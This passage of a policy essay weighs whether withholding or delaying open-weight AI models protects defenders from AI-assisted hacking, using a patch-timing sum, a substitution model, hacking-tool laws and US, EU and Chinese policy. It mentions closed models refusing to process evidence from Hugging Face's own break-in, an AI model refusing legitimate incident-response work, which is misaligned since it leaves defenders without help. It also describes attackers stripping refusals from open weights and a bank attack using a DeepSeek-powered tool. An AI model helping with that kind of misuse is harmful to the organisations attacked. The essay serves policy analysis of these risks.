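The lag runs from the day defenders get the closed model until a developer has an open-weight model that is just as capable. The release delay is any extra time that developer holds back the weights. Suppose the lag is five months, the delay is half a month, and a company needs six and a half months to deal with its flaws:

5 + 0.5 − 6.5 = −1 month

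Attackers would then have a comparable model for a month while the company's flaws were still open. Other organisations would get very different answers, as these assumed figures show:

| Organisation | Months to find | Months to fix | Months to install | Spare time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a browser that updates itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Company that installs updates slowly | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | −1 |
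| Hospital with a scanner that needs its maker's approval | 1 | 3 | 9 | −7.5 |

A release delay like Z.ai's gains the slow company half a month, but the company would gain two months by installing updates in two months instead of four. The hospital can't rely on any delay a developer is likely to offer, so it has to protect the scanner another way, such as by disconnecting it from the rest of the network.

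The sum is only a rough guide, because some attackers get a closed model to help them sooner, and others need time after the release to get the new model working and choose targets. It also has to be redone after each major improvement in closed models, because a better model finds flaws that the last one missed.

Early access helps most when the defenders who get it maintain software that many other people use. A small mail-order company benefits when the makers of its server software fix flaws in that software, but nobody with early access is likely to check the company's own code. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the public release to results instead of a date. The developer would wait until defenders had tested their fixes, covered the open-source code that other products depend on, and helped organisations that couldn't manage alone.

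### Whether withholding delays the right people

Withholding a model helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. That depends on what each group can use instead, which is the main subject of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* For each group, the paper estimates how much ability a release would add after t years:

added ability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get a substitute. The term e^(−λt) is the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years.

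Suppose attackers would need five years on average to get a substitute for the model (λ = 0.2) and defenders would need eight months (λ = 1.5). If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), releasing it adds 0.82 to the attackers' ability a year later and 0.22 to the defenders', so withholding it mainly holds back attackers.

If attackers need six months on average (λ = 2) and defenders two years (λ = 0.5), releasing the model adds 0.14 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, so withholding it mainly holds back defenders. But if the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, the attackers' figure rises to 0.68 and they gain more from the release than defenders do. The right decision also depends on how much harm or protection each group would produce with the added ability.

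State hackers and rich criminal groups are more likely to get a capable model even if its developer withholds the weights. They can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or distil a hosted model, while a small hospital has none of these options. Unskilled attackers have few substitutes for a capable model, so nearly everything a release offered would be new to them. Withholding should therefore work best against this group, but only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

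The paper also compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. Early access followed by release does best in the paper's main example. But across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is most often the best policy (43.6 percent), followed by early access (31.3 percent), permanent control (18.3 percent) and immediate release with almost no safeguards (6.8 percent).

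These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions, and they aren't the odds that each policy is right. Permanent control, for example, is best in 7.7 percent of cases with a narrower range and 32.3 percent with a wider one. The paper also probably overrates safeguards in open weights. Its main example assumes they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, which is unlikely once copies without refusals are easy to find.

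### After release: updates, hosts and hardware

Once attackers have a model, faster software updates give them less time to exploit each flaw. Risky Business argues that governments should concentrate on securing public and private systems, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Keeping the models from them permanently is probably impossible, but a delay of a few months can still help defenders a lot if they use the time.

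Basic precautions also work against attackers with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They also cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Network monitoring can therefore help organisations catch these attacks, though later models may be quieter.

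Hosting sites already remove some models that uploaders advertise for attacks. According to Lawfare, some proposals in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability would make large American sites more careful, but it wouldn't affect file sharing or sites in other countries. It would also cut off the many customers who use Chinese models lawfully.

Companies that rent out computing power can refuse customers, though this matters only for very large models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI processors, which most criminals would have to rent. A provider can verify a customer's identity and close an account after complaints. But it usually can't tell what a customer is running without inspecting the customer's data, which would defeat much of the purpose of private hosting.

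Stricter checks can also block defenders in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to process evidence from a break-in at the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests that organisations running critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers could give known incident responders emergency access, limited to one case and logged in detail for the provider to review afterwards. Emergency access would need strong protection against stolen logins, because attackers would want it too.

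### What laws against hacking tools did

Governments faced a similar problem with ordinary hacking tools, which both criminals and security professionals use. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime. Prosecutors must show that the person intended the program to be used for a crime. The article exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, and countries can opt out of much of it.

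Britain made it a crime in 2008 to supply a tool while believing that it is likely to be used in a computer offence, even if the supplier doesn't want that. Security researchers worried that this covered almost everything they published. Guidance eased the worry by telling prosecutors to consider whether a tool was made mainly for crime and whether it has many legitimate users. Prosecutors have used the law against people who ran criminal services, including Adam Mudd, who ran a booter called Titanium Stresser as a teenager and was sentenced to two years in 2017.

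Germany's 2007 law covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Some researchers took their tools offline or moved them abroad because it was unclear whether a program's purpose depended on its author, its user or what it could do. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court resolved most of this uncertainty by finding that the law doesn't cover dual-use tools. It covers a program only if somebody developed or altered it to commit crimes.

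The most ambitious attempt came in 2013 from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. Its members wanted to keep surveillance tools away from repressive governments, so they added controls on the systems that create, run and deliver "intrusion software" and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

When the US government proposed its version in 2015, security researchers and companies sent in hundreds of objections. Under the proposal, a researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to the foreign company that had to fix it, and an international company might have needed one to share a testing tool with its staff abroad. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications.

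The American government dropped the proposal and negotiated changes. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted people who share technical information to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States brought in narrower rules in 2022, with an exception that allows many exports without a licence.

Nobody has measured well whether any of these laws reduced attacks. They did let prosecutors charge people who openly sold tools to criminals, but their vaguer provisions discouraged some legitimate research. Similar laws could apply to somebody who removes a model's refusals and advertises the modified model for break-ins. They would be much harder to use against somebody who uploads the same model with a neutral description, or against the model's original developer.

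Export controls are also limited because China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose rules exempt software that is freely available to the public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes the same gap in an American rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of some closed models' weights but not of published weights. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule before companies had to comply.

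### Current policy in the United States, the EU and China

The US government supports open-weight models in principle and doesn't generally require a licence to publish one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework covered only closed models and explicitly didn't restrict open ones after release. Companies that take part give the government up to 30 days to review a model and limit their staff's access to it in the meantime.

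The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told AI companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. The government has kept the framework secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found in mid-October that it was still unclear which models it covered. No public document shows that the framework has been extended.

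Even an extended framework would depend on developers volunteering. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The best open-weight models, however, come from Chinese companies. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that American companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the government, but that China "doesn't care about that."

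Congress has focused on competition with China. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment, which later required a $5 billion replacement programme.

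*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, regular testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would mostly reduce American organisations' dependence on Chinese models. They would do little to stop a criminal from downloading one, and a strong American open-weight model would give criminals another option.

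The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act excuses developers who publish weights under a free licence from some paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A code of practice from July 2025 lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess.

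A threshold based on training can miss a capable model. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, uses about 40 billion parameters for each token and trained on 27 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took

6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10^24

calculations, which is below the threshold, although post-training adds to the total. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

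The Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and it lets the Commission order a recall. A recall could force a company to take down its download page, but copies already downloaded would remain. The Act is also poorly suited to regulating people who remove refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally counts as its new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes far less.

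China's AI rules mostly cover services that the public uses inside the country. Providers have duties on content, personal data and labelling, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says the rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The government also has a policy of promoting open-source AI abroad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that China's rules give the government no power to recall copies of models in other countries.

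### The cases for restriction and for openness

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. On this view, even a temporary restriction helps the organisations that take longest to adapt.

The House chairmen point to break-ins in late September and early October 2026 at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is among the most serious attacks publicly linked to an open-weight model. It is stronger evidence of harm than anything available when Lambert first replied to the warnings, but it doesn't prove that open weights were necessary, because DeepSeek also sells hosted access and the attacker might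 have managed with another model.

Supporters of openness reply that restrictions often burden the wrong people. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. It favours relying on the companies that provide access to models rather than on export controls. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic does in closed ones.

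Open weights also protect countries from losing access to models because of another country's decisions. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's two most advanced models applied only to foreign users. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as one of several backups, partly because defenders in allied countries lost access without warning.

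Some people oppose both banning open models and exempting their developers from obligations. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also looks for a path between open and closed. This position is reasonable when it means testing a model before release or delaying the release, since a developer can do both. It is less clear what a developer could do about hacking ability that makes the model valuable to defenders, since no known safeguard built into the weights would survive their release.

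National rules also cover only some of the available open-weight models. According to an essay on Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. According to another essay there, export controls would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

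A change in Chinese policy would have more effect. According to the House report, the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. At release, Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 111 days further behind closed models in general ability than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights and hacking ability followed the same pattern, open-weight models would fall about 3.6 months further behind. The slow company in the earlier example would then have 2.6 months to spare instead of being a month late. Attackers would still have every Chinese model published before the change.
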